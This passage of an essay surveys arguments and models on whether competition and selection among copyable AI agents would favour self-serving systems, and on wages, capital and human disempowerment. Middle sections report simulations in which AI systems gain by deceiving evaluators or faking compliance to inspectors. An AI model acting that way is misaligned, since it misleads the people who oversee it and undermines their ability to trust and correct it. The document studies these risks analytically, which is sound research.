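The figure of thousands of modifications an hour comes from a story that Hendrycks labels speculative. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, put today's cycle of training and deployment at three months to a year. At that pace, 45 rounds would take between 11 and 45 years. But companies can rewrite an agent's instructions or switch to a competitor's model much faster than they can train a new one, so some traits may go through far more rounds than others.

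Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against the idea that selection will build something complicated, like an eye, out of many small improvements, and much weaker against the spread of a simple trait that already exists. A reader commenting on his essay imagined self-copying machines with a circuit that stops them from replicating. If one machine's copies came out with that circuit broken, a single step of selection would be enough for disaster. Corner-cutting seems more like the broken circuit than like an eye. American retail chains in the 1990s copied their methods loosely and went through few generations, but they still transformed the industry's average productivity.

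Yudkowsky's remark about human intelligence may matter more for AI than his remarks about copying, because intelligent designers can change a trait a lot in one round, without waiting for a rare variant to spread. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how fast a population adapts when its environment changes, with and without learning. With selection alone, the time needed grows without limit as the better behaviour gets rarer at the start, and if nobody has it the population never adapts. If systems can also learn and pass on what they learned, each round closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. At a fifth per round, about nine-tenths of the original gap is closed after ten rounds. Trying out several variants and keeping the best is faster still.

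In the model, speed helps only if the evaluator has the right target. If the target is wrong, generating more variants brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as its measured performance improves. Selection on real results can eventually correct this, but perhaps slowly. The model's ranking of the mechanisms follows partly from the assumption that every variant moves towards the target. Still, the transmission term seems likely to matter more for AI than for animals, which would make the outcome depend heavily on what developers reward.

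### Models that include people's choices

In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion, a probability of doom above 80%, without a formal model to support it.

Cowen wanted any such model to include two assumptions. The first is that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and he doubted that most people want ruthless assistants. The second is that people can use principal-agent contracts, which reward someone for acting on another's behalf. He added that if AI systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

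Both requests are reasonable, and several models from 2026 include something like them. In Harris's model, people fully control how much computing power each AI system's descendants receive (fitness, in the Price equation), while the systems design those descendants (transmission).

Under these rules, fitness doesn't have to rise, because each system might design a worse successor. Harris gets a firmer result by assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which then only copies itself. Under those assumptions, nearly the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness it can reach.

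If real capability and deceiving evaluators each add to a system's fitness, selection pushes both capability and deception to their maximum. So Cowen's first assumption doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because a system can please people by misleading them. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Systems could still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing by fooling people.

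This result depends on deception always being an advantage. Harris doesn't model evaluators who learn from being fooled, or AI systems that react to one another. A developer who caught deceptive systems often enough could make deception a disadvantage, as in the corner-cutting example.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates populations of models that spread according to their scores on safety tests. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and a belief counts as deceptive if it scores well but does harm. When scores had no relation to real value, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from about a quarter to 35%. In another version, 10% of the initial beliefs came from a deceptive group, and 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Comparing those two figures exaggerates the rise, because the 32% also includes harmful, high-scoring beliefs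 from the other groups.

Selecting harder for high scores made little difference to deception in these simulations, so they are weak evidence that selection pressure caused it. They are more useful as tests of remedies. Better evaluators reduced deception but also lowered test scores, which a company might not accept. When Eicher changed the tests in response to the models without using the other remedies, the models' real value fell. Combining better evaluators, changing tests and random changes to the models cut the deceptive share by about nine percentage points, with no significant loss in scores.

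Cowen's contracts have a close counterpart in Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI. Helping people costs an AI system a fraction *c* of the resources it could otherwise use to multiply. People give helpful systems a reward *B*, measured as a fraction of a system's normal output. They reward a helpful system with probability *s* and a self-serving one, by mistake, with probability 1 − *s*. Selection favours full helpfulness when

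(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*

If helping carries a 10% disadvantage and people judge correctly nine times in ten, the reward has to be at least 12.5%. If people judge no better than chance, no reward is large enough.

Selection can favour some helpfulness even when helping isn't rewarded. Systems of the same kind may all fail together, and if people then restore the helpful ones first, helping gives a system some protection against such failures. But the effect is small. If such a failure happens in 2% of rounds and helping puts a system at a 10% disadvantage, selection favours helping at most a fifth of the time, and even less often as AI systems become able to restore themselves.

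Lo and Zhao also find that punishment can be too harsh. In their example, honest compliance reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking compliance reduces it by 15%, and inspectors misjudge one system in ten. Honest systems spread fastest if the penalty cuts an offender's growth by between about 12% and 56%. Openly self-serving systems win if the penalty is lighter. A heavier penalty favors fakers, because inspectors sometimes punish honest systems by mistake but never punish fakers. Heavy penalties would do no harm if inspectors never misjudged an honest system, so better inspection may help more than tougher punishment.

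Good behaviour that people have established in this way may not last once people lose control over copying. If people then treat all systems alike, and fully helpful systems are copied 5% less each round than fully self-serving ones, the ratio of the first group to the second falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 rounds. But when the advantages were smaller, Lo and Zhao's simulated populations typically took between 600 and 2,200 rounds to get close to their final mix. A population could therefore look well behaved for a long time while slowly getting worse.

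Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, show how selection can preserve a minority behaviour. Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of rounds and obeying a rule of conduct in the other 20%, and only copies that choose the rewarded action multiply. A line of systems that always finishes the task dies out the first time the environment rewards obeying the rule. The line that grows fastest has 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% obey the rule. The exact split depends on this all-or-nothing copying, which is unrealistic. Brennan and colleagues also find that later training on tasks alone can undo what a system has learned about conduct, although this takes longer when the system has more experience to overcome.

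Selection also acts on how people use AI. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models people who can ignore AI, use it to complement their own skills, or use it as a substitute for them. Both uses beat ignoring AI, but substitution can spread in a population of people who use AI as a complement. This could happen even if the AI systems were perfectly well behaved.

These models have the explicit assumptions Cowen demanded, but they don't give a probability of doom. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values for the main quantities in their model, leaving out rewards. In 2.4% of them, selection favoured enough helpfulness for humans to survive. When they assumed more frequent failures, more accurate judgement, help that burdened the helper less and less need for help, the figure was 99.7%. The real values are so hard to estimate that they chose the ranges for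 illustration, so neither figure is the probability that humans will survive.

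## Limits on past competition that copyable agents could remove

Competition may have gone well for people partly because it was never very intense. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. The essay uses Moloch, a god to whom people supposedly sacrificed children, as a name for the pressure on competitors to sacrifice whatever they value to keep up with one another. Alexander imagines some rats that reach an island with plenty of food and have time to make art. They multiply until the island is full. Some then abandon art to spend longer looking for food, and slightly more of their young survive. After enough generations no artists are left, and any rats that take up art again soon die out.

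Alexander gives four reasons why human life isn't much like that: people have spare resources, bodies have physical limits, firms and politicians have to please customers and voters, and people can coordinate. He expects technology to weaken the first three, and he doubts that coordination will be strong enough to make up for that.

### The four restraints

While there is a surplus of resources, people can spend time on music or philosophy without losing everything to someone who doesn't. Alexander compares the present to the time just after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat. That surplus lasts until others arrive and multiply. Copyable agents could use up a surplus much faster than people could, because they can multiply much faster. But they would probably also produce a lot, and the surplus per agent would shrink only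 if their numbers grew faster than output.

Physical limits protect even people whom nobody cares about. A slave owner who doesn't let his slaves eat or sleep soon gets less work out of them. Skilled work is also hard to supervise. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient slave owners often paid wages or let slaves buy their freedom because this was more profitable than whipping them. An AI system doesn't sleep, and the owner of a tired upload could replace it with a copy saved after a good night's rest. The owner could also run many copies on the same task to learn how much they can do, which would make slacking harder to hide. Agents would still need hardware, energy and cooling, but an owner can supply these without treating an agent well.

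Firms have to please people whose money or work they need, which protects those people for as long as the need lasts. In Alexander's example, an Ethiopian coffee plantation can't let quality fall too far, because Americans would stop buying, or let wages fall too far, because its workers would leave. These protections could fail if the owners found a pesticide that raised yields but made customers ill without their knowing why, if there were five applicants for every job, or if a robot could pick coffee more cheaply. A copyable agent that could do the work would both replace workers and add applicants, because an employer could run as many copies as it had hardware for. Firms would still have to please whoever had money, but that might not include people who used to live on wages. Human voters would keep their influence only if copies didn't each get a vote, because otherwise a party could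 win elections by copying agents that supported it.

Coordination can stop a race that everyone dislikes. Fishermen who are polluting a lake can agree to fit filters and punish anyone who doesn't. This works only if the enforcers are stronger than those who want to break the agreement, and Alexander thinks an AI system more powerful than everyone else combined would have no reason to comply. Copies of an agent might coordinate more easily with each other because they start out with the same goals, but they wouldn't necessarily coordinate for the benefit of humans.

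In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay doesn't distinguish well enough between two problems. The first is like an arms race, where each country would prefer that both spent less, so both gain from an agreement they can trust. The second is that some agents might want nothing except to grow. Carlsmith calls them locusts, and imagines them burning up an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something, even making paperclips, might lose ground to them, and the locusts would have no reason to agree to slow down. Alexander's rats could illustrate either problem, depending on whether the survivors still miss art.

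### Why people don't already live at the subsistence limit

One limit on past competition is that hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible. Bostrom points out that a man with that aim would donate to sperm banks as often as they let him. Most men don't, because people evolved to desire sex and feel attached to their children, but not to care much about having descendants in the abstract. Contraception then made it easy to have sex without having many children. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that people's inherited desires no longer fit the conditions they live in. If technology and society froze in their present state, he would expect selection to remove the mismatch eventually, perhaps by spreading a stronger wish for children or an instinctive dislike of birth control.

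The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in *This is the Dream Time* (2009). He thinks our distant descendants will remember the present as a brief and strange era when people were rich enough to act on false beliefs, and on values that don't help them reproduce, without suffering much for it. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, already grow much faster than the rest. Unless strong central controls prevent it, Hanson expects such groups to grow faster than the economy in the long run and bring average income back down to near subsistence. The economy can't stay ahead of them forever, because even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms.

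This prospect looks remote for biological humans. The historian Bret Devereaux argues in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) that Malthus mistook a temporary phase for a permanent trend. Populations grow very fast after death rates fall and before birth rates do, but so far each society has gone through this phase only once. Forecasters expect the world's population to peak at around 10.5 billion later this century, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many people.

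Fast-growing groups also have to keep their children as members. Alexander notes that Quiverfull, a Christian movement that favours very large families, itself admits that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If a couple has ten children and eight leave, the two who stay only replace their parents.

Copying removes both of these obstacles, since a copy needs no childhood and shares the original's values, including any wish to make more copies. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that at least some people alive today would upload themselves and make many copies if they could, so that wish would not have to evolve first.

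### How quickly copying could use up a surplus

Suppose that a population of copyable agents starts out rich, with an average income 100 times what it costs to run one of them. Their total income grows by 20% a year, which is much faster than any large economy grows today, and their number doubles every month. After *m* months, average income as a multiple of running cost is

100 × 1.2^(*m*/12) / 2^*m*

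Income per agent falls to 1, the subsistence limit, when *m* = ln 100 / (ln 2 − (ln 1.2)/12), or about 6.8 months. By then there are about 111 times as many agents, but their total income has risen by only 11%.

Neither higher starting incomes nor faster economic growth would delay the limit for long. If average income began at 10,000 times running cost, the limit would arrive in less than 14 months. If total income grew tenfold every year, the limit would be postponed only to about nine months. Bostrom notes that a welfare programme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let uploads copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt. Settling space at the speed of light wouldn't solve the problem, because the resources within reach would grow only as a power of time, while the population could keep doubling.

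Average income could reach the limit even if most agents didn't want copies. If one agent in a million doubled its numbers every month and the others never copied themselves, this would take about 27 months. Because this is an average, agents that lived off property and didn't copy themselves could stay rich, provided that the others didn't take their property away.

The example depends heavily on how fast hardware becomes available. Somebody has to build and power 111 times as many computers in seven months, and chip factories and power stations currently take years to build. If a hardware shortage let the population double only once a year, the limit would arrive in about nine years. If the population could double only every two years, it would take about 28. If hardware grew by no more than 20% a year, average income would never fall.

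The example also assumes that extra agents add nothing to total income, but more workers usually produce more. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects an economy of uploads to double every month or so, mainly because its population grows. If total income and population both double every month, average income stays the same.

Even so, Hanson expects wages to fall almost to the subsistence limit. As long as a worker earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another copy, and the extra copies compete for the same work until the profit is gone. This argument doesn't require output to lag behind population. The economy could be enormously rich, but most of the gains would go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as land, energy or hardware.

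Unrestricted copying is also an assumption. A reader of *This is the Dream Time* objected that whoever is in charge would probably restrict reproduction where it caused problems. But restricting agents that want to copy themselves might not be enough, because a company that owns an AI system has a commercial reason to run more copies as long as they pay for themselves, whether or not the system wants anything.

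### What agents might give up to stay competitive

Bostrom worries more about what agents would have to become to earn a living than about poverty, which wouldn't by itself make the future worthless. He describes two ways these changes could go badly.

He calls the first scenario the mindless outsourcers. Engineers learn to separate an upload's mental abilities into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload can then hire a specialised arithmetic module to do its accounts and stop doing arithmetic itself. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that examines its goals and makes its decisions. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so there is pressure to standardise. Some uploads enjoy doing their own thinking, but it's less efficient, and over time they lose out to uploads that outsource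 more.

Bostrom fears that the economy could end up full of systems more intricate than a human brain, none of them conscious, with nobody left to benefit from all the wealth. He compares these systems to companies, which most people value only for what they do for people. He doesn't mind if machines replace biological bodies, since he thinks a conscious mind on a computer would matter just as much.

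In the other scenario, "all work and no fun", agents stay conscious but do little that is worth doing for its own sake. People enjoy friendship, jokes, sport and art because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not keep helping. Bostrom imagines that the most successful agents might spend all their time on dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

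One reason for hope is that apparently useless activities can advertise useful qualities. A large tail is such a burden that only a healthy peacock can grow one, so peahens that prefer large tails tend to get healthy mates. Human music, wit and generosity may have evolved partly in this way, as signals that are hard to fake. If future agents also needed to impress one another, play and art might survive competition, and perhaps consciousness might too.

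Bostrom can't rule this out, but he doubts it. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and agents that copy themselves don't need mates. They might also have ways to prove their abilities that use fewer resources. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on a borrower's expensive watch, and in future an auditor might inspect an agent's mind directly. Some displays also aren't worth preserving. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, for example, competed for status by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth.

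The point about auditing seems especially strong for copyable agents, since a buyer can test one copy thoroughly and learn a lot about the others. It's weaker for qualities such as loyalty, which may depend on situations nobody has tested. Some costly gestures might survive as a way to show commitment, but they could just as easily destroy wealth, like the Kwakiutl ceremonies, as produce something people enjoy, like a good concert.

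### Hanson's happier version

Hanson accepts much of this reasoning about wages but is far less gloomy about the resulting lives. In *This is the Dream Time* he predicts that descendants living near subsistence will be "basically happy". The uploads in *The Age of Em*, or "ems", earn barely enough to keep running and spend at least half their waking hours working hard. But most live in beautiful virtual surroundings, without illness or intense hunger or pain. They have friends and lovers, and almost all have personalities close to the human range. Most are copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work, so they are extremely capable and love their jobs. Biological humans mostly live in comfortable retirement on their investments in the em economy.

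Subsistence would mean something different for an upload than for a medieval peasant, who was often hungry and likely to lose a child. If an upload can afford to run at all, pleasant virtual surroundings may cost very little extra. Bostrom also assumes, in calling the work "drudgery", that the workers don't enjoy it, but employers could choose to copy people who do.

Hanson adds that most ems would remember plenty of recent leisure, but this could be true even if ems spent almost all their time working. Suppose an em rests for a day and then makes 1,000 copies of itself, each of which works for a day and then ends. Every copy remembers a day of rest, but 1,000 of the 1,001 days lived were working days. This may not matter much if ems really do love their work. Their happiness would depend on whether the most productive workers are also the happiest, because competition would favour the most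 productive either way.

Hanson's world also contains minds that are still recognisably human. He suggests that this era might last only a year or two by the calendar, although fast-running ems would experience it as millennia, and that something even stranger might follow. Bostrom's outsourcers live in a world where engineers can take minds apart, so he and Hanson could both be right about different periods.

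Hanson has since become more cautious about how societies would return to stronger selection. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written about fifteen years after the original essay, he admits that he hadn't thought much about how hard and painful that return might be.

### Is competition ever that intense?

In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the world mostly doesn't behave as Alexander's examples suggest. Companies don't keep putting poison in the coffee. Most people who lived in Malthusian conditions still had lives outside work, and almost none of the cells in a human body are cancerous.

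His explanation, in the follow-up *Perfect Competition*, is that writers like Alexander have in mind the economist's idealised model of perfect competition, in which there are many buyers and sellers, identical products, complete information, free transport and no barriers to entering or leaving the market. If any of these conditions fails, prices can stay above costs, which gives sellers some room to do things that aren't strictly efficient. Real markets almost never meet all the conditions. Mowshowitz thinks that even farmers' markets, a common textbook example, fall far short of them.

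He also argues that extreme competition tends to destroy itself. People with nothing to spare stop raising children, maintaining infrastructure and defending useful norms. Eventually a shock hits that they can't cope with, the whole system collapses, and something else replaces it.

This is a good reply to the claim that competition must already have ruined everything, but it's much weaker against copyable agents, as Mowshowitz accepts. He says that it isn't enough against an AI system with general intelligence far beyond that of humans, and that shocks may no longer help in a static, technologically advanced future. Copying would also bring the market for work closer to his list of conditions, because copies of one agent are nearly identical products and anyone with the hardware can offer them.

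Even perfect competition doesn't leave everyone with nothing to spare, though Mowshowitz sometimes implies it does. It removes profits above the normal return, but the owners of scarce land or energy can still earn a lot. Some of them could spend the money on art, or on keeping less efficient minds running.

Other critics think that a little slack or kindness can make a big difference. In *Studies On Slack*, Alexander later argued that moderate competition can produce fitter animals than total competition, because some improvements require several steps that are useless or harmful at first. A company that gave its agents time to experiment might therefore beat one that didn't, although competition would preserve only as much experimenting as eventually proved profitable. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that niceness can win if people are 95% selfish rather than completely selfish. That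 may well be true of people as they are, but it doesn't help if selection gradually removes the 5% of each person that is unselfish.

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes the idea that people owe what they value to weak competition. He thinks affection, curiosity and anger at cheats evolved under harsh competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and that a lack of competition mostly produces random drift. He also points out that plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean without one species taking over. When one species becomes very common, others gain from evolving ways to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage.

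Millidge is probably right that intense competition can produce things worth having. But he also says that cooperative values evolve only when agents have roughly equal power, remember how others have behaved and have some prospect of meeting again. The agents also have to be bad enough at calculating that a general rule against stealing serves them better than judging each opportunity to steal separately. Very capable agents might not need such rules, and they might merge instead of trading. Millidge does think that even the most powerful agent may have to fear a coalition of all the others. This gives some reason to hope that AI systems would treat each other decently, but much less reason to expect decency towards humans, who would bring little power to any coalition.

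### Premises that remain unproved

Nobody has shown that the things people value make an agent less efficient. Bostrom concedes that the most efficient minds might be roughly human. A mathematical module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, and both might need a matching executive module. Standard parts could then be almost useless, and an uploaded mind that outsourced its thinking would lose to one that kept its mind whole. Bostrom doubts this because human minds had to work within the limits of biological brains, which can't copy parts of themselves or exchange large amounts of data. Without those limits, a very different design might be better. Today's AI systems do much valuable work without closely resembling human brains, which is some evidence for his view. It's weaker evidence that efficient minds would lack consciousness, since nobody knows which kinds of system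 are conscious.

Even if leisure and art do put agents at a disadvantage, the size of the disadvantage matters. Suppose that agents without hobbies double their numbers every month, while agents with hobbies make 10% fewer copies. The ratio of agents with hobbies to agents without them then halves in about 13.5 months. If hobbies reduce copying by only 0.1%, the same change takes about 115 years, and in that time new technology could easily alter which traits help agents compete. So the argument also depends on competition staying intense and rewarding the same traits for long enough that small disadvantages add up.

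Copying might also be restricted. Governments might license or tax it, or a singleton might control it everywhere. A partial limit might achieve little, because a tiny group that ignored it could soon outnumber everyone who obeyed it, as in the example of one agent in a million. But to do so, the group would need about as much hardware as everyone else combined, and a project of that size would be hard to hide.

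## Wages, property and political power when human work is replaceable

Most people live by selling their work. If copyable agents did the same work for much less, people would have to live off property or rely on the state. Both depend on laws that somebody has to enforce, so it also matters how much power people would have once nobody needed their work.

### What comparative advantage doesn't guarantee

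People could still have work even if an AI system were better than them at everything. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently. Each should concentrate on whatever it gives up least to produce, called its comparative advantage. The same reasoning applies to people and AI systems.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can analyse 100 datasets or write ten letters, while a person can analyse one dataset or write five letters. To write one letter, the AI system gives up ten analyses, while the person gives up only a fifth of one. So together they get more done if the person writes the letters.

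The person may still be unable to live on this work. Five letters save half an hour of computing time. If computing time costs $1 an hour, no employer will pay the person more than 50 cents an hour, because the AI system would write the same letters for that amount. If the person's living costs come to $5 for every hour of work, the job pays at most a tenth of what they need. Horses were in a similar position once tractors could do the same work for less than the cost of feeding a horse.

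The wage rises if computing time becomes scarce. Suppose the price of an analysis rises to 20 cents. An hour of computing time can now earn $20, so letters written by computer become more expensive, and the person's five letters are worth $10. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, relate this to the question of whether people would trade with ants. Even a vastly more capable agent can't do everything at once, so it might pay others to do its least valuable work.

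But expensive computing time also gives companies a reason to build more data centres. If they can supply another hour for $1, competition will eventually bring the price back to about $1 and the person's wage back to 50 cents. Better software also lowers the wage. If a new AI system can write 100 letters an hour, the person's five letters save only three minutes of computing time, worth $1 even at $20 an hour.

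### How wages behave in economic models

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model what might happen to wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by how much computing each would take. In their model, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and that level keeps rising.

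Automation affects wages in two ways. It makes the economy more productive, which increases demand for the tasks that only people can do. It also leaves more people competing to do those tasks. In the baseline model, a unit of capital does as much of an automated task as a unit of labour. If *K* is the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do, labour stays scarce as long as

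Φ < *K* / (*K* + *L*)

Beyond that point, there are more people than the remaining human tasks require. Some of them have to do work that machines can also do, so employers don't have to pay anyone more than it costs to use a machine.

In Korinek and Suh's model, suppose there are three units of capital for each unit of labour and tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). The wage is then 1 when machines can do no tasks, 2.25 when they can do half, and 1 again when they can do 75% or more. More capital postpones the fall. With nine units of capital for each unit of labour, the wage is still 4 when machines can do 75% of tasks, and it doesn't return to 1 until they can do 90%. Korinek and Suh therefore describe the outcome as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

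If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse however much people save. They collapsed in Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation within 20 years and within five. Wages can rise forever if human tasks have no maximum complexity and enough very hard ones remain. In another scenario, wages collapse after a sudden burst of automation but recover once enough capital has accumulated.

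Wages can rise for a long time before they fall, so wage gains from automation so far are limited evidence about its long-run effect. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that further automation should raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, even as it reduces labour's share of output. They attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to labour's falling share. This is good evidence that a smaller share need not mean lower pay. But in Korinek and Suh's model, wages also rise early on while labour's share falls, even in cases where wages later collapse.

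Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wage levels. He assumes AGI arrives and computing power then grows without limit. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy, and "supplementary" if it can, as with live performance.

In his model, AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it too. Comparative advantage doesn't reserve any of these jobs for people. If only people produced energy, for example, they couldn't increase supply fast enough, and the shortage would hold back everything else. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but, as with the letters, its pay can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace the worker.

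Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second and that of a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does, replacing the world's 8 billion people would take far more than all of today's computers can provide. But if the computers' total capacity reached 10^30 operations per second, labour's share would be less than 1%, and Restrepo cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10^54.

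Wages could still be good even if they were a tiny share of an enormous economy. Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Suppose some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way. If they could produce more there than they were paid outside, the economy would gain from moving them, which can't happen in a competitive economy that already uses its workers efficiently. So their wages outside must be at least as high as before.

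Restrepo's proof seems to conflict with the example of the worker on 50 cents an hour because it assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in a zone without AI would also need farmland and fuel, and would have to outbid data centres and robot factories for them. In Korinek and Suh's model, a fixed supply of an input such as minerals also makes the outlook for wages worse. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails in such cases, but he expects AI to help increase the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that even if wages fell, the total of wages, rents and other income from scarce resources would still rise. Someone who lived on wages and owned no land could still be worse off.

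The proof also compares wages with those in a world without AI, so wages could still rise and then fall steeply. Restrepo expects a fairly smooth transition if the techniques for automating work already exist and computing power limits their use. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for the techniques, a worker's pay can drop overnight when somebody automates the last task that needed their skills.

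These results could change if robots improve slowly. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to tasks that are easy for people but hard for computers, such as moving around and handling objects. If these tasks require enough computing, people could keep some physical bottleneck work for a long time, and labour would keep a positive share of income. Societies could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Reserving jobs would be a political choice, though, and the output lost by delaying automation grows as machines improve.

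High pay in the remaining jobs may not help most people. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes how total labour income can collapse because the number of human jobs shrinks, even if pay in those jobs holds up or rises. Workers as a group then have almost nothing to save, so people who planned to live off capital would need to have acquired it earlier.

### Living off capital

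Retired people with investments already live on income that others' work produces, and humanity could perhaps do the same while AI systems did the work. High returns would make even modest savings valuable. An investment of $50,000 earns $2,500 a year at a 5% return but would earn $50,000 at a 100% return, which could pay for a good life if necessities didn't become much more expensive.

But most people have few investments. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% own no stocks. The richest 1% hold 54% of the public stock that American households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. Many people's main asset is a house, which doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy.

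Trammell and Patel started a debate by reviving the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth keeps concentrating unless wars or taxes intervene. They think he was wrong about the past, because extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them. When the rich accumulated capital, they therefore lowered the return on it and raised wages. But robots could use the extra tools. After full automation, almost all income would go to owners of capital, and those who started rich and saved most would keep pulling further ahead.

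The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is now 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. By one estimate, it might reach 0.95 under full automation, while the highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment that makes cheap labour more productive.

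The proposed remedy is a steep tax on capital, especially on large inheritances, which would probably have to be international because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and sends all new investment to the second after the first raises its tax. At a 5% return, the second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take less than a year.

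In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital would take all income, because investors keep adding capital only if the return covers its loss of value plus whatever they require for waiting. AI chips lose about 30% of their value each year, according to a study that Trammell and Patel cite. If savers want 5%, chips have to earn 35% of their value every year. Progress makes old chips obsolete faster, and a shortage of land or energy could lower what new ones earn. This is a good argument against labour's share falling to zero, but the remaining share might still be too small to live on.

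Other critics question whether today's owners would keep their property. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, a stable world that continues to support human life. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* (2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still be governed by the property laws of 2025.

Millidge (2025), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects humans to lose their share of capital even if nobody steals it. Europe's landowning aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, but within 200 years they had become minor players. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital, and much of the growth went to new firms that landowners didn't own. Owning a share of everything might have protected them,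 but that is hard even now because ordinary investors can't buy shares in most start-ups. In an AI economy, AI systems would probably know more about new opportunities than human investors did.

Readers of Millidge's essay replied that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. That may be true of the families that survived, and it fits one of Bostrom's two senses of being outcompeted, in which a group stays comfortable while its share of wealth shrinks. Another reader made the stronger objection that people wouldn't be at a disadvantage if AI systems worked wholeheartedly for their owners, just as the aristocrats would have done well if many of the industrialists had been devoted to enriching them. So Millidge's conclusion depends on AI systems keeping some of the gains for themselves, or on most human owners being left with systems that are worse at investing.

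### Bostrom's three doubts

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect eudaemonic agents by letting them spend their own money on the lives they value.

Property rights may not hold. Powerful competitors could take property in a coup or in many small attacks, or they could influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but they would probably lose more than they gained because they would be less productive. Nobody owns most of the universe yet, so even perfect enforcement wouldn't stop faster-growing agents from claiming it first.

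In an open conflict, eudaemonic agents might not all be on the losing side. Bostrom expects shifting alliances rather than a war between two camps, and advanced agents might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance by letting others inspect their minds. Eudaemonic agents who joined the winning coalition early could then be permanently safe, though Bostrom regards this as a wasteful and dangerous way to reach security.

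Bostrom also doubts that owners' values would last. Some would change their minds, and others would leave their wealth to heirs who cared only about growth. Even a slow drift adds up if it goes in one direction. If 1% of eudaemonic wealth passed to such owners each generation and none came back, half would be gone after 69 generations. He suggests that uploads could limit the drift by giving a trusted copy of themselves the power to reverse changes to their minds.

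The survival of worthwhile ways of life is a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they pay. A million people might all want such lives to exist in the distant future, but each knows their own contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else. They might all prefer a compulsory fund, but somebody would have to set one up and enforce contributions.

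Governments exist partly to solve problems like these, by enforcing property rights and taxing people to fund public goods. That helps only if governments keep serving people who no longer contribute much.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also can't function without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. If AI replaces that work and thought, the second reason weakens, which leaves people with less power to steer. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may also pursue the reward more effectively than people did. This could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone.

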